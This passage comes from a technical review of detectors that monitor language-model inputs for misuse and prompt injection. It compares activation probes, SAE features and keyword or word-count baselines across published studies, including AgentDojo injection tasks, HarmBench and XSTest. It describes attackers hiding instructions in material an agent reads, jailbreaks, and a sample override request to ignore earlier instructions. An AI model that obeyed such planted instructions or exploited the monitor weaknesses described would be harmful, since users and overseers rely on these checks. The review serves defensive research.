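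LASR also has an example of an alarm improving while its AUROC fell. Gao trained a detector to maximise partial AUROC for FPRs up to 10%. Its full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. However, Gao had already seen the test results before trying this, and a version aimed at the 5% budget reduced the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%. The experiment shows that a detector with a higher AUROC can be a worse alarm, but it doesn't show that partial AUROC is a better training target.

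### A threshold that failed on new tasks

AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Gao ran each case ten times. A case counted as caught if the detector flagged any run in which the agent obeyed the attacker, and as a false alarm if it flagged any run in which the agent behaved safely. Many cases included both kinds of run and could count as both, so the resulting rates differ from the usual TPR and FPR.

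A probe that averaged activations over all tokens had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. The threshold depended on the highest-scoring safe attempt in each calibration case. If a few of those scored above nearly every unsafe attempt, the threshold had to be above nearly every unsafe attempt too, however well the probe ranked the rest. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because the AUROC compares single attempts and the detection rate is for groups of ten. Gao's main probe, which used the last token, had an AUROC of 0.803 on whole cases and caught two of the 38.

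At the 10% budget, the detectors raised about twice as many false alarms as intended. The main probe raised them in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text baseline and the joint model each did so in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The test tasks evidently differed from the calibration tasks, and using text did not prevent the extra false alarms. Results also differed between tasks in ways that an overall rate doesn't show. At the 5% budget, every successful detection and both of the text baseline's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack.

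The joint model did not improve on the text baseline at either budget. At the 5% budget, it caught one case and the baseline caught two. At 10%, both caught the same 22 cases. Cross-validation before the test had already suggested that the probe would add nothing. The results also changed greatly with the number of attempts per case. At the 5% budget, the text baseline caught 36% of unsafe cases with one attempt and 5% with ten, although only 14 unsafe cases remained in the one-attempt test.

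The probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on ST-WebAgentBench, but Gao set no alarm threshold because the 23 harmless calibration units were fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% budget. Reporting an FPR of zero would have been misleading, because a detector that flags nothing always has an FPR of zero.

Gao graded Models Under Pressure and LASR at restricted predictive value, and the other two settings at representation accessibility. No setting reached alarm-policy validity. This partly reflects rules Gao chose, including a minimum TPR of 80% at both budgets, which some operators would consider too strict. Small samples also limited what the tests could show. AgentDojo had 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance. The analyses of Models Under Pressure and LASR were retrospective, since earlier results on both were already known. The largest gain, on Models Under Pressure,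 was over a baseline that used only words, so the gain might have been much smaller against a language-model classifier.

Gao measured neither the cost of reviewing or blocking requests nor the benefit of stopping an unsafe action, so calculating a net benefit from the results requires further assumptions. The 5% and 10% budgets are 50 and 100 times the FPR in the running example. If one request in 10,000 is misuse, a detector that used its full 5% budget would raise about 50,000 false alarms per million requests. Even if it caught all 100 misuse requests, its precision would be only about 0.2%.

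## Do detectors built on internals beat keyword and word-count filters?

The experiments below compare probes on raw activations with keyword and word-count filters, which need the least compute of the alternatives. If a probe can't beat these filters, an operator has little reason to read a model's internals.

A probe with an AUROC near 1 may have learned only vocabulary. Researchers often take harmful requests from a dataset of attack prompts and harmless ones from a dataset of everyday instructions, so words such as "bomb" and "malware" are common in one class and rare in the other. Activations encode a request's words as well as its meaning, so a probe can learn to separate the classes by words alone. A word-count classifier trained on the same examples shows how much of the probe's score could come from vocabulary.

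### When the words give the label away

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate several sets of harmful prompts from ordinary instructions and questions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. They then trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often each word or short sequence of words occurs in each class. These were between 84% and 100% accurate, and most were above 95%. Because word counts alone score so close to the maximum, these tests can hardly show that a probe detects anything except wording, although an improvement from 95% to 99% would still remove four fifths of the errors.

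The results depend on the task. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained a TF-IDF classifier on single words and word pairs for four tasks, including jailbreaking, which means trying to talk a model out of its safety rules. Their main subject was moving probes between models, so they compared it with probes trained on Qwen-2.5-7B and transferred to other models. They also report how the probes did on the original model:

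| Task | Word counts | Probe on original model | Probe moved to Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.952 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Content moderation | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.836 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.966 |

Word counts did best on jailbreaking and came close to the original probe on content moderation. They were far behind on sentiment, where "not bad" is praise even though it contains "bad". Sentiment isn't misuse, but probes should have a similar advantage on misuse tasks where meaning depends as much on context.

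None of these studies tested a plain keyword filter alongside a probe, but a result from Lee and Kondor implies what TPR one such filter would have had. Every jailbreak in their test set contained at least one of the 50 words that their TF-IDF classifier found most predictive, so a filter that flagged any input containing one of those words would have had a TPR of 100%. Its FPR is unknown and could be very high if the list includes common words.

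*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* tested keyword flags and hand-written rules, but only against other detectors that read text. The best detector changed from one test set to another. A simple lexical baseline stayed competitive with fine-tuned language models even when the harmless prompts contained wording typical of attacks. But the rules have obvious gaps. They gave a score of 8.4 to a request to ignore earlier instructions and encode a secret word, and 0.9 to a request for the next steps in a real software exploit and help hiding the evidence. The rules give most weight to phrases that try to override instructions, and the second request contains none.

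### What probes learn from easy examples

Wang and colleagues also tested their probes on datasets not used in training. Accuracy was 79 to 95% on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, but only 0 to 31% on HarmBench and 0.4 to 43% on AdvBench, which both contain harmful requests.

These figures come from a fixed cut-off, so the accuracy on HarmBench is the TPR at that cut-off. A badly placed cut-off can produce a low TPR, because the harmful prompts might all score just below it and still rank above the harmless ones. That explanation is less likely here because, in nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones, which is worse than flagging prompts at random. The probe on Gemma-3-27B, trained on one of the harmful sets, flagged 10% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. A stricter cut-off would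 also have caught none, so this probe would be useless at any FPR that an operator could accept.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", for example. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the resulting harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded these to remove their typical phrasing, the probes flagged only 0% to 17%. The probes had learned more than a list of dangerous words, but part of what they had learned was the style in which people write test prompts. A word-count classifier could make the same mistake by learning to associate word pairs such as "how to" with misuse.

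The probes also reacted to alarming words in harmless contexts. They flagged 40 to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set with questions such as how to kill a Python process.

Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models were right at least 96% of the time on AdvBench, HarmBench and two harmless sets, so they could evidently make the distinction, at least when asked. The probes read activations from prompts without that question, where the same information may have been less accessible. They also used only the last token's activations, the pooling method that worked worst for McKenzie and colleagues. Changing the layer or the type of classifier didn't solve the problem, but Wang and colleagues trained every version on examples that a probe could separate by style and vocabulary.

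### Removing the cue words

As a control, Lee and Kondor removed every test prompt that contained any of the 50 most predictive words for its task. On toxicity, the word-count classifier's AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.751, while the transferred probe's rose from 0.951 to 0.969. On content moderation, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.784 and the probe's rose from 0.836 to 0.907, though the probe's confidence interval ran from 0.72 to 1. For jailbreaking, the removal left no harmful prompts to test.

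This control is bound to hurt the lexical baseline, because the researchers choose the words from the baseline's own weights. It shows that the probe can detect toxicity without those words. How useful that is to an operator depends on how often real misuse occurs without them.

Researchers can also test probes by removing highly predictive words from the prompts. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that this reduced the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10, and concludes that the probes had relied on surface cues. However, the edited prompts still contained a strong signal, which the probes scored in the wrong direction. A probe with no information would have an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of 0.10 means that a random harmful prompt scores below a random harmless one 90% of the time, so reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.90.

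An invented example shows how editing can cause this. Suppose that a probe does nothing but count cue words, and that every harmful prompt has three of them and every harmless prompt has one:

| Test prompts | Harmful score | Harmless score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cue words removed from both classes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cue words removed from harmful prompts only | 0 | 1 | 0 |

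Losing the cue words would explain a fall to 0.5, but for the score to fall below 0.10, something else must differ between the classes after editing. The removal may have affected harmful prompts more than harmless ones, or the probe may associate the remaining words with harmless requests. Deletion could also leave the harmful prompts shorter or less grammatical. The collapse is good evidence that the probe depended on the cue words, since it would otherwise have kept its ranking, but only weak evidence that the activations contain nothing about intent.

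Three additions would make such a test easier to interpret. Deleting the same number of words at random from each prompt would show how much damage deletion does by itself. Training a new probe on the edited prompts would show whether the activations still contain a usable signal. Running a word-count classifier and a length-only classifier on the edited prompts would show whether that signal comes only from the editing.

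### Matching the vocabulary

A better control is to write or select pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that use the same words, so nothing has to be deleted. *The Illusion of Intent* also used such pairs, which exposed further weaknesses in standard probes. In a small pilot study, training on such pairs made probes much more robust.

Lee and Kondor built balanced test sets in which the two classes had similar vocabularies:

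| Task | Word counts, standard test | Word counts, matched test | Moved probe, standard test | Moved probe, matched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.904 | 0.706 | 0.951 | 0.852 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.934 | 0.778 |
| Content moderation | 0.867 | 0.725 | 0.836 | 0.767 |
| Sentiment | 0.845 | 0.831 | 0.966 | 0.969 |

The probe's lead on toxicity grew from 0.05 to 0.15, but the probe still trailed word counts on jailbreaking. If the matching had made the vocabularies the same, word counts would have scored close to 0.5, so their AUROC of 0.828 on jailbreaking means that many lexical clues remained.

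Lee and Kondor argue that their probes also need fewer labels. On the standard toxicity test, a word-count classifier with 25 labelled examples reached 0.668, while the transferred probe exceeded 0.9 without any labels for the new model. But the probe had already been trained with labelled text on its original model. A word-count classifier trained on that same text would need no labels for the new model either, because it uses only the text.

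XSTest provides closer matching, since its authors wrote unsafe prompts to contrast with the safe ones. "How can I kill a Python process?" has a counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on most of these prompt types and tested them on the rest, always keeping a safe type and its unsafe contrast together. The text classifiers used single words, word pairs, strings of three to five characters, or only the length of the prompt. Character strings worked best. Tsatsos then tested the detectors on OR-Bench, an independent set of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous:

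| Detector | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Character strings | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |

On XSTest, every probe beat the text classifier in all eight rounds of testing, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average. This is the clearest evidence here that a probe for harmful requests can detect more than which words a request contains. On OR-Bench, the probes' lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and for Llama the confidence intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlapped.

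At their default cut-off, the probes flagged 59 to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and 29 to 42% of its harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. They flagged only 0 to 3% of ordinary instructions, which are probably closer to most live traffic, but even a 1% false-positive rate is ten times the rate in the running example of a service with a million requests. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

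Tsatsos and Wang and colleagues trained their probes on different data, which may explain why their XSTest results seem to disagree. Wang and colleagues' probes, which flagged 40 to 80% of the safe prompts, had learned from datasets whose classes differed obviously in style. Tsatsos's probes had learned from other XSTest prompts, in which alarming words did not predict the label. The studies also used different metrics, and a probe can flag many safe prompts at a poor cut-off yet still rank unsafe ones higher. Even so, the contrast suggests that a probe learns to use more than vocabulary only if its training examples require it.

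*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes a harder test of lexical baselines, though it studies a task other than misuse detection. The researchers trained probes to predict whether an AI agent would need to look something up to fulfil a request, whether it would need to process the information, and whether it would need to change something in the outside world. They then wrote 220 queries with misleading wording. One query gives the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock" and asks how many the report lists. The title suggests a live inventory check, but the answer is already in the query.

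The probes got all three labels right on 92.5 to 94.8% of 920 ordinary queries, compared with 83.3 to 86.0% for the text baselines. On the misleading queries, the probes reached 58 to 62%, compared with 39% for a word-count classifier, 36% for one that also used character strings, and 37% for one based on sentence embeddings. The embeddings came from a separate language model, so the probes' advantage was not limited to methods that ignore word order. Still, the misleading words lowered the probes' accuracy by at least 30 percentage points. On queries designed to mislead about whether information needed processing, the word-count classifier was right only 44% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. This is another case in which a changed relation between words and labels reversed a detector's judgement.

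### Length and position

Matching the vocabulary doesn't remove every shortcut. If harmful prompts are longer, for instance, a detector can succeed by estimating length. Testing for this with a length-only classifier takes almost no compute. Tsatsos's length-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.508 on XSTest, which is about chance, so length explained practically none of the probes' success on that dataset.

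The same check gave a very different result for prompt injection. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) examined probes on six open models, using AgentDojo's simulated tasks. The usual test compares the moment just after the agent reads an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. A classifier given only seven numbers, four about the position in the conversation and three about text lengths, had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes. A word-count baseline alone might not have exposed the problem, because a classifier given only the latest tool output has no information about where that output falls in the conversation.

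Kale and Vishwanath therefore built two kinds of harmless case for each attack. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. Against clean twins, the seven-number classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The standard probes' median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87 in applications they had seen in training, so they had still learned something about injections. But at the default cut-off, they flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes.

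Adding both kinds of case to the training data cut these false positive rates to 17% and 11%, and raised the AUROC against clean twins to 0.98. Each addition fixed a different shortcut. The probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes when only twins were added, and 37% of twins when only look-alikes were added. In applications seen in training, the new probe would send about 74,000 of every million tool outputs to a more expensive second check, compared with 315,000 for the standard probe.

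A stricter cut-off hides much of the difference between the two probes. When Kale and Vishwanath set the cut-off to flag 1% of the training applications' normal outputs, both probes needed about the same number of second checks. The new probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard one. Most of this gain came from a better way of fitting the classifier, which caught 91% with the old data. The new data still reduced the share of look-alikes flagged from 22% to 2%.

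The new training data also helped the lexical baseline, a TF-IDF classifier that read only the latest tool output. It flagged 81% of look-alikes when trained on the standard data and 4% when trained on the new data. With the new data, it separated attacks from clean twins at least as well as the probe did. The probe was better at catching attacks written as plain text, without the usual formatting, and its cut-off transferred better to new applications. Both detectors may have benefited because AgentDojo reuses the same attacker's bank account or email address within an application. If Kale and Vishwanath had trained only the probe on the new data, they would have credited the activations with an improvement that the TF-IDF classifier also got from that data.

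### The margin over the strongest baseline

A probe's lead also depends on which lexical baseline the researcher reports. On XSTest, Tsatsos's single-word classifier scored 0.679 and the character-string classifier scored 0.728, so reporting only the single-word result would have made each probe's lead look about 0.05 larger. McKenzie and colleagues tried several word-count methods and compared their attention probe with the best one, which did significantly worse than the probe.

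Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, makes the probes' margin over the strongest baseline the main result. The probes predicted whether a small model would refuse a factual question or answer it wrongly. This isn't misuse detection, but the method would be the same. Kazei trained four baselines that had no access to the model's activations. One used word counts, another used numerical features of the text, and the other two added the question's topic and its expected difficulty. The probe beat the strongest baseline by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B the margin was 2.2 points, no larger than the variation between test folds. When Kazei used the Qwen probe to predict whether answers would be correct, the margin across all questions was 2.4 points, again within the noise.

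A probe can show a small lead just because its best layer was chosen. Kazei's probe score for Qwen is the highest of 29, one for each set of activations, while the baseline score is the highest of four. Suppose all 33 classifiers are equally accurate and each measured accuracy has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of 29 would then exceed its true accuracy by about 4.1 points on average, and the best of four by about 2.1, so a probe with no advantage would appear to lead by about two points. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, which reduces the effect, but Kazei warns against reading much into margins of a couple of points. Tsatsos and Kale and Vishwanath avoid the problem by choosing each probe's layer on training data before they score the test prompts.

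Even without this bias, the margin between the probe and the word-count classifier wouldn't measure how much either adds to the other. That requires a joint model of the two. An operator who already runs a probe could add the classifier with almost no extra compute.

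## Do sparse autoencoder features beat raw-activation probes?

SAE probes and raw-activation probes both read a model's internals, so comparing them tests only whether the SAE's features help. The features add no information to the activations, but they might put the existing information in a form that a small classifier can learn from fewer examples. If one feature responds to ways of turning a pathogen into an aerosol, an SAE probe needs only one weight for that idea. A raw-activation probe has to learn the right combination of thousands of numbers, and it may learn one that works only on its training examples. Researchers therefore expected SAE probes to help most when labels are scarce or wrong, or when new requests differ from the training data.

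### Bioweapons prompts

In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published preliminary results, which they asked readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. They trained classifiers on harmful and harmless synthetic prompts about biology, then tested them on other synthetic sets and a set written by people. They worked first with an 18-layer research model and then with Claude 3 Sonnet, using an SAE with a million features.

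On the synthetic prompts, SAE probes that took each feature's maximum over the whole prompt matched or slightly beat raw-activation probes. On the human-written prompts, the raw-activation probe for Sonnet was slightly ahead. The largest gap was on a synthetic set that the researchers translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into other encodings. On that set, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation probe had 0.90.

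Taking the maximum over all tokens and training the SAE on extra biology text both helped the SAE probes on synthetic prompts. Neither helped on the human-written prompts, where reading only the last token worked better. The human-written results count for more, because those prompts are the closest to what an operator would screen. Bricken and colleagues suspected that taking the maximum led to overfitting, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt. They concluded that raw activations were a strong baseline and might be preferable where performance matters most.

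### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether the advantage was general. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another, and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B. As a baseline, they used five methods a practitioner might try on raw activations: logistic regression, nearest neighbours, XGBoost, a small neural network, and regression on a compressed version of the activations.

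They called their test the "quiver of arrows". Each method is an arrow, and the test measures whether a practitioner does better with SAE probes in the quiver. For each dataset, it works as follows:

1. Train every method, and score each one on validation data.
2. Choose the baseline method with the highest validation AUROC, and call it m₀.
3. Add the SAE probes to the candidates, choose again in the same way, and call the winner m₁.
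4. Score both winners on test data that played no part in the choice.

gain = AUROC_test(m₁) − AUROC_test(m₀)

The gain is zero whenever a baseline wins both times, and it can be negative, as in this invented example:

| Method | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| XGBoost on activations | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| SAE probe | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The practitioner chooses logistic regression and gets 0.90 on the test data when the SAE probe isn't available, but chooses the SAE probe and gets 0.89 when it is, a gain of −0.01. A researcher who instead trained many SAE probes and reported the best test score could make SAE features look useful by luck alone.

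This test measures a form of incremental value, but unlike with a joint model, the practitioner picks one method and discards the rest. The test would therefore not detect the value of an SAE probe that is weaker overall but catches cases the raw-activation probe misses.

With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. There were six SAE probes and five baselines, so if all eleven had been equally good, an SAE probe would have had the best score on about half the datasets instead of 12%.

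Kantamneni and colleagues then tried four conditions that they expected to suit SAE features better. Two of these were scarce data, with 2 to 1,024 training examples, and class imbalance, with 5% to 95% positive examples. In some settings, SAE probes were selected as the best method on up to 40 datasets, but adding them never meaningfully improved average performance.

For the other two conditions, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on raw activations, because choosing a method by its validation score made little sense. In one condition, they flipped up to half of the training labels, and the validation labels were wrong too. In the other, they changed the test prompts, for example by translating them. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with wrong labels, and they often did worse on the changed prompts.

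Few of the 113 tasks resemble misuse detection, and even the most imbalanced training sets had a much higher share of positive cases than live traffic does. The results are therefore stronger evidence against SAE features being better in general than against their being better for one particular kind of misuse. Better SAEs might also change the result. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

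### How pooling changes the winner

The probes in those tests read only the last token, whereas Bricken and colleagues took the maximum over the prompt. Maximum pooling suits SAE features because each is supposed to respond to something recognisable, so its maximum shows whether that thing appeared anywhere in the prompt. The maximum of a single raw coordinate usually has no such meaning, so using the same pooling rule for both probes can seem fair but put the raw-activation probe at a disadvantage.

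Kantamneni and colleagues gave the raw-activation probe a pooling rule that suits it better, a form of attention pooling:

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation vector for token t, and both sums run over all the tokens in the prompt. The list v holds the probe's usual weights, and q is the second list that attention pooling learns. The share of datasets on which an SAE probe won depended heavily on which tokens each side could read:

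| SAE probe reads | Raw-activation probe reads | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens, by maximum | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever of the two validates better | Last token or all tokens, by attention | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent improvement in the second row came from reading more of the prompt, and more than half of the wins disappeared when the baseline could also read more of it. The researchers drew 60 datasets for this test, but the percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If those are the counts, the fall from 19.6% to 8.7% is a difference of only five datasets.

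### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

The closest test to general misuse detection came from Google DeepMind in March 2025. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on a chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, and created harmless prompts that looked dangerous by putting harmful text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in it. A separate test set used different datasets, jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

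The raw-activation probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the separate test set. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with five or more features were close to perfect on familiar data but did worse than the raw-activation probe on the new prompts, where the researchers had expected them to do better.

Because the baseline already scored 0.999, this experiment could not have shown much benefit from SAE features, but it did show a loss. These raw-activation probes also performed far better than those of Wang and colleagues, which missed more than half of the harmful requests in AdvBench, one of the sources of DeepMind's new prompts. The training data may explain the difference, since Smith and colleagues had removed formatting differences between the classes and added misleading examples of both. The metric may also contribute, since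 Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off.

A further experiment showed that the SAE itself was losing useful information. Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, so the probe was no longer limited to a few features. Its AUROC was only 0.002 below that of the raw-activation probe on familiar test data, but 0.048 below on the new prompts. On those prompts, it ranked about 5% of harmful–harmless pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 0.1% for the raw-activation probe. Training the SAE further on chat conversations reduced the AUROC gap on the new prompts to 0.039.

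Bricken and colleagues had found something similar. Where their SAE probe trailed the raw-activation probe, adding a score based on the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct closed the gap. Surprisingly, the unreconstructed part alone worked about as well as either the features or the full activations. They suggested that their SAE underestimated the strength of features, which would leave traces of every feature in the unreconstructed part.

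Researchers disagreed about what the negative result implied about SAEs. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers. In his view, the experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, rather than the quality of the SAE. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept. Nanda's point is the relevant one for choosing a detector, because an accurate account of the model's concepts doesn't help an operator if a plain probe catches more misuse. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They also noted that an SAE can represent a misleading cue just as clearly as a genuine sign of harm, so a probe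 limited to a few features may still rely on misleading ones.

### Where SAE probes did better

A month later, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI reported the opposite result in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They used GPT-4o's activations to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 passages that experts had labelled. SAE probes that took the maximum over all tokens outperformed raw-activation probes that read only the last token. The researchers tried two ways of letting the raw-activation probes read every token, a maximum and an average of rescaled vectors, but both made the probes worse. They did not try attention pooling, which had removed more than half of the SAE wins in Kantamneni and colleagues' study.

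Tillman and Mossing's film-review task shows how much pooling can matter. The last token seems to carry most of the information about whether a review is favourable. With little training data, the SAE probe that took the maximum over all tokens did worse than the raw-activation probe on the last token. The SAE probe became competitive again when they used the SAE's values for the last token, before the step that sets most of them to zero.

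Adding a question about harassment or violence after the passage also improved the raw-activation probe, without an SAE. The improved probe needed fewer labelled examples than the SAE probe and performed about as well when there were many. Combining the question with SAE features did not substantially improve performance further.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They added up each feature's values over all the tokens and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. On multilingual toxicity, classifiers using these yes-or-no features had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and TPR) of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for raw-activation probes. The raw-activation probes again used only the last token, so the comparison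 doesn't separate the benefit of the features from the benefit of using the whole text. Text length may also affect the result, since longer texts have more chances to exceed the fixed threshold of 1.

The SAE features had the highest peak scores in that study, but their scores also varied more between languages and layers. Gallifant and colleagues describe the raw-activation probe as the more stable alternative. An operator who can't test every configuration on realistic traffic might therefore prefer the probe.

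Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports the positive result that is hardest to explain by pooling, though the company was evaluating its own method. The paper describes detectors for personal data, such as names and addresses, in messages to an AI agent run by the Japanese company Rakuten. This task differs from misuse detection but involves a similar difficulty. Privacy prevented Goodfire from training on real messages, so it trained on synthetic ones and tested on real ones.

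The detectors had to label each token separately, so the SAE probe and the ordinary raw-activation probe both read one token's vector at a time. The SAE probe found more of the personal data in real messages than the raw-activation probe did, and its performance dropped less from synthetic to real data. It also beat attention probes on raw activations, even after Goodfire tried many settings for them. Rakuten deployed the SAE probe.

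Goodfire's SAE probe did better than the raw-activation probe on Japanese text and on a mixture of Japanese and English, but not on English alone with data like the training set. The SAE probe's advantage with deliberately wrong labels is harder to interpret, because most of those tests used a random forest, a collection of decision trees, for both kinds of probe. A decision tree examines one number at a time, which suits features that each have a meaning. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found that decision trees worked better on SAE features than on raw activations, though worse than logistic regression on either.

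### Can the results be reconciled?

The designs differ in a way that roughly tracks the results:

| Study | SAE probe read | Raw-activation probe read | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | All tokens | All tokens or the last | SAE on synthetic prompts, raw on human-written ones |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, main test | Last token | Last token | Raw |
| Smith and colleagues | All tokens or a fixed one | All tokens or a fixed one | Raw |
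| Tillman and Mossing | All tokens | Last token | SAE |
| Gallifant and colleagues | All tokens | Last token | SAE |
| Goodfire | One token at a time | One token at a time, or all by attention | SAE |

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, points out that Gallifant's and Kantamneni's teams both examined pooled SAE features, so pooling alone can't explain their disagreement. The experiments do show that a stronger baseline shrinks the SAE probes' advantage. Explaining the rest of the disagreement would require using the same model, data, feature selection and classifier in both comparisons.

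The text used to train the SAE is another possible cause. Results on other languages conflict. In one of the tasks used by Kantamneni and colleagues, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after they translated the prompts into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Tillman and Mossing also found that SAE probes trained on English transferred poorly to other languages. But Bricken and colleagues found the largest advantage for SAE features on translated prompts, and Goodfire found one in Japanese.

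Both favourable results came from SAEs trained on relevant text, with extra biology in one case and a large amount of Japanese in the other. Training an SAE needs no labels, so an SAE probe can benefit from unlabelled text that an ordinary raw-activation probe can't use. This may explain both results. The improvement Smith and colleagues got from chat data fits this explanation, but none of these experiments isolates the effect. If the explanation is right, an operator with few labelled examples but plenty of unlabelled traffic has the best reason to try an SAE probe.

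Work from 2026 has not settled whether SAE features beat raw activations for detecting misuse. *When Benchmarks Lie* tests both on malicious prompts, but mainly examines how well detectors work on new datasets. Other comparisons come from related problems. *VFUSE* (2026) looked for hazardous designs in a model that generates proteins. SAE features beat raw activations at one layer, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had trained SAEs at five places in two models.

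*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) examined images that attackers had altered to mislead a model. On medical images like those in training, its SAE detector did slightly worse than a detector that used raw activations. On new kinds of images, the raw-activation detector's precision fell from nearly perfect to about 70%. But when the attack method changed, both detectors did much worse if they were applied to the layer that passes image information to the language model.

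The probe that Cunningham and colleagues describe for Claude reads raw activations from every layer, not SAE features. The six studies in the table give AUROC, F1 or the share of cases found as their main results, rather than TPR at the very low FPRs such a system needs. Even the studies favourable to SAEs therefore don't show whether SAE features would catch more misuse at an FPR of 0.1%. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe on raw activations when the target is known. They see a stronger case for an SAE when people can reuse its features to investigate many questions.

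### Interpretability as the added value

An SAE probe that only matches a raw-activation probe could still be the better choice if its features help people find and correct mistakes. Bricken and colleagues found in their own data that their SAE classifier gave a large weight to a feature for academic formatting, which has nothing to do with whether a prompt is harmful. The feature was active in 10 to 15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and most of its activity came from harmless ones. The raw-activation classifier depended on the same cue, although this wasn't visible in its weights. The misleading cues that the researchers found by examining individual raw activations had much less influence on either classifier.

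After the researchers removed the formatting feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic sets, where formatting did predict the labels, and stayed about the same on the human-written prompts. Removing the feature would help only on prompts where formatting no longer predicts harm.

Smith and colleagues similarly found that one of the features that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. They then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions. They doubted they would have noticed this with linear probes alone unless they had read through the data. Correcting the data also improved the raw-activation probe, so their comparison may understate what SAEs contributed.

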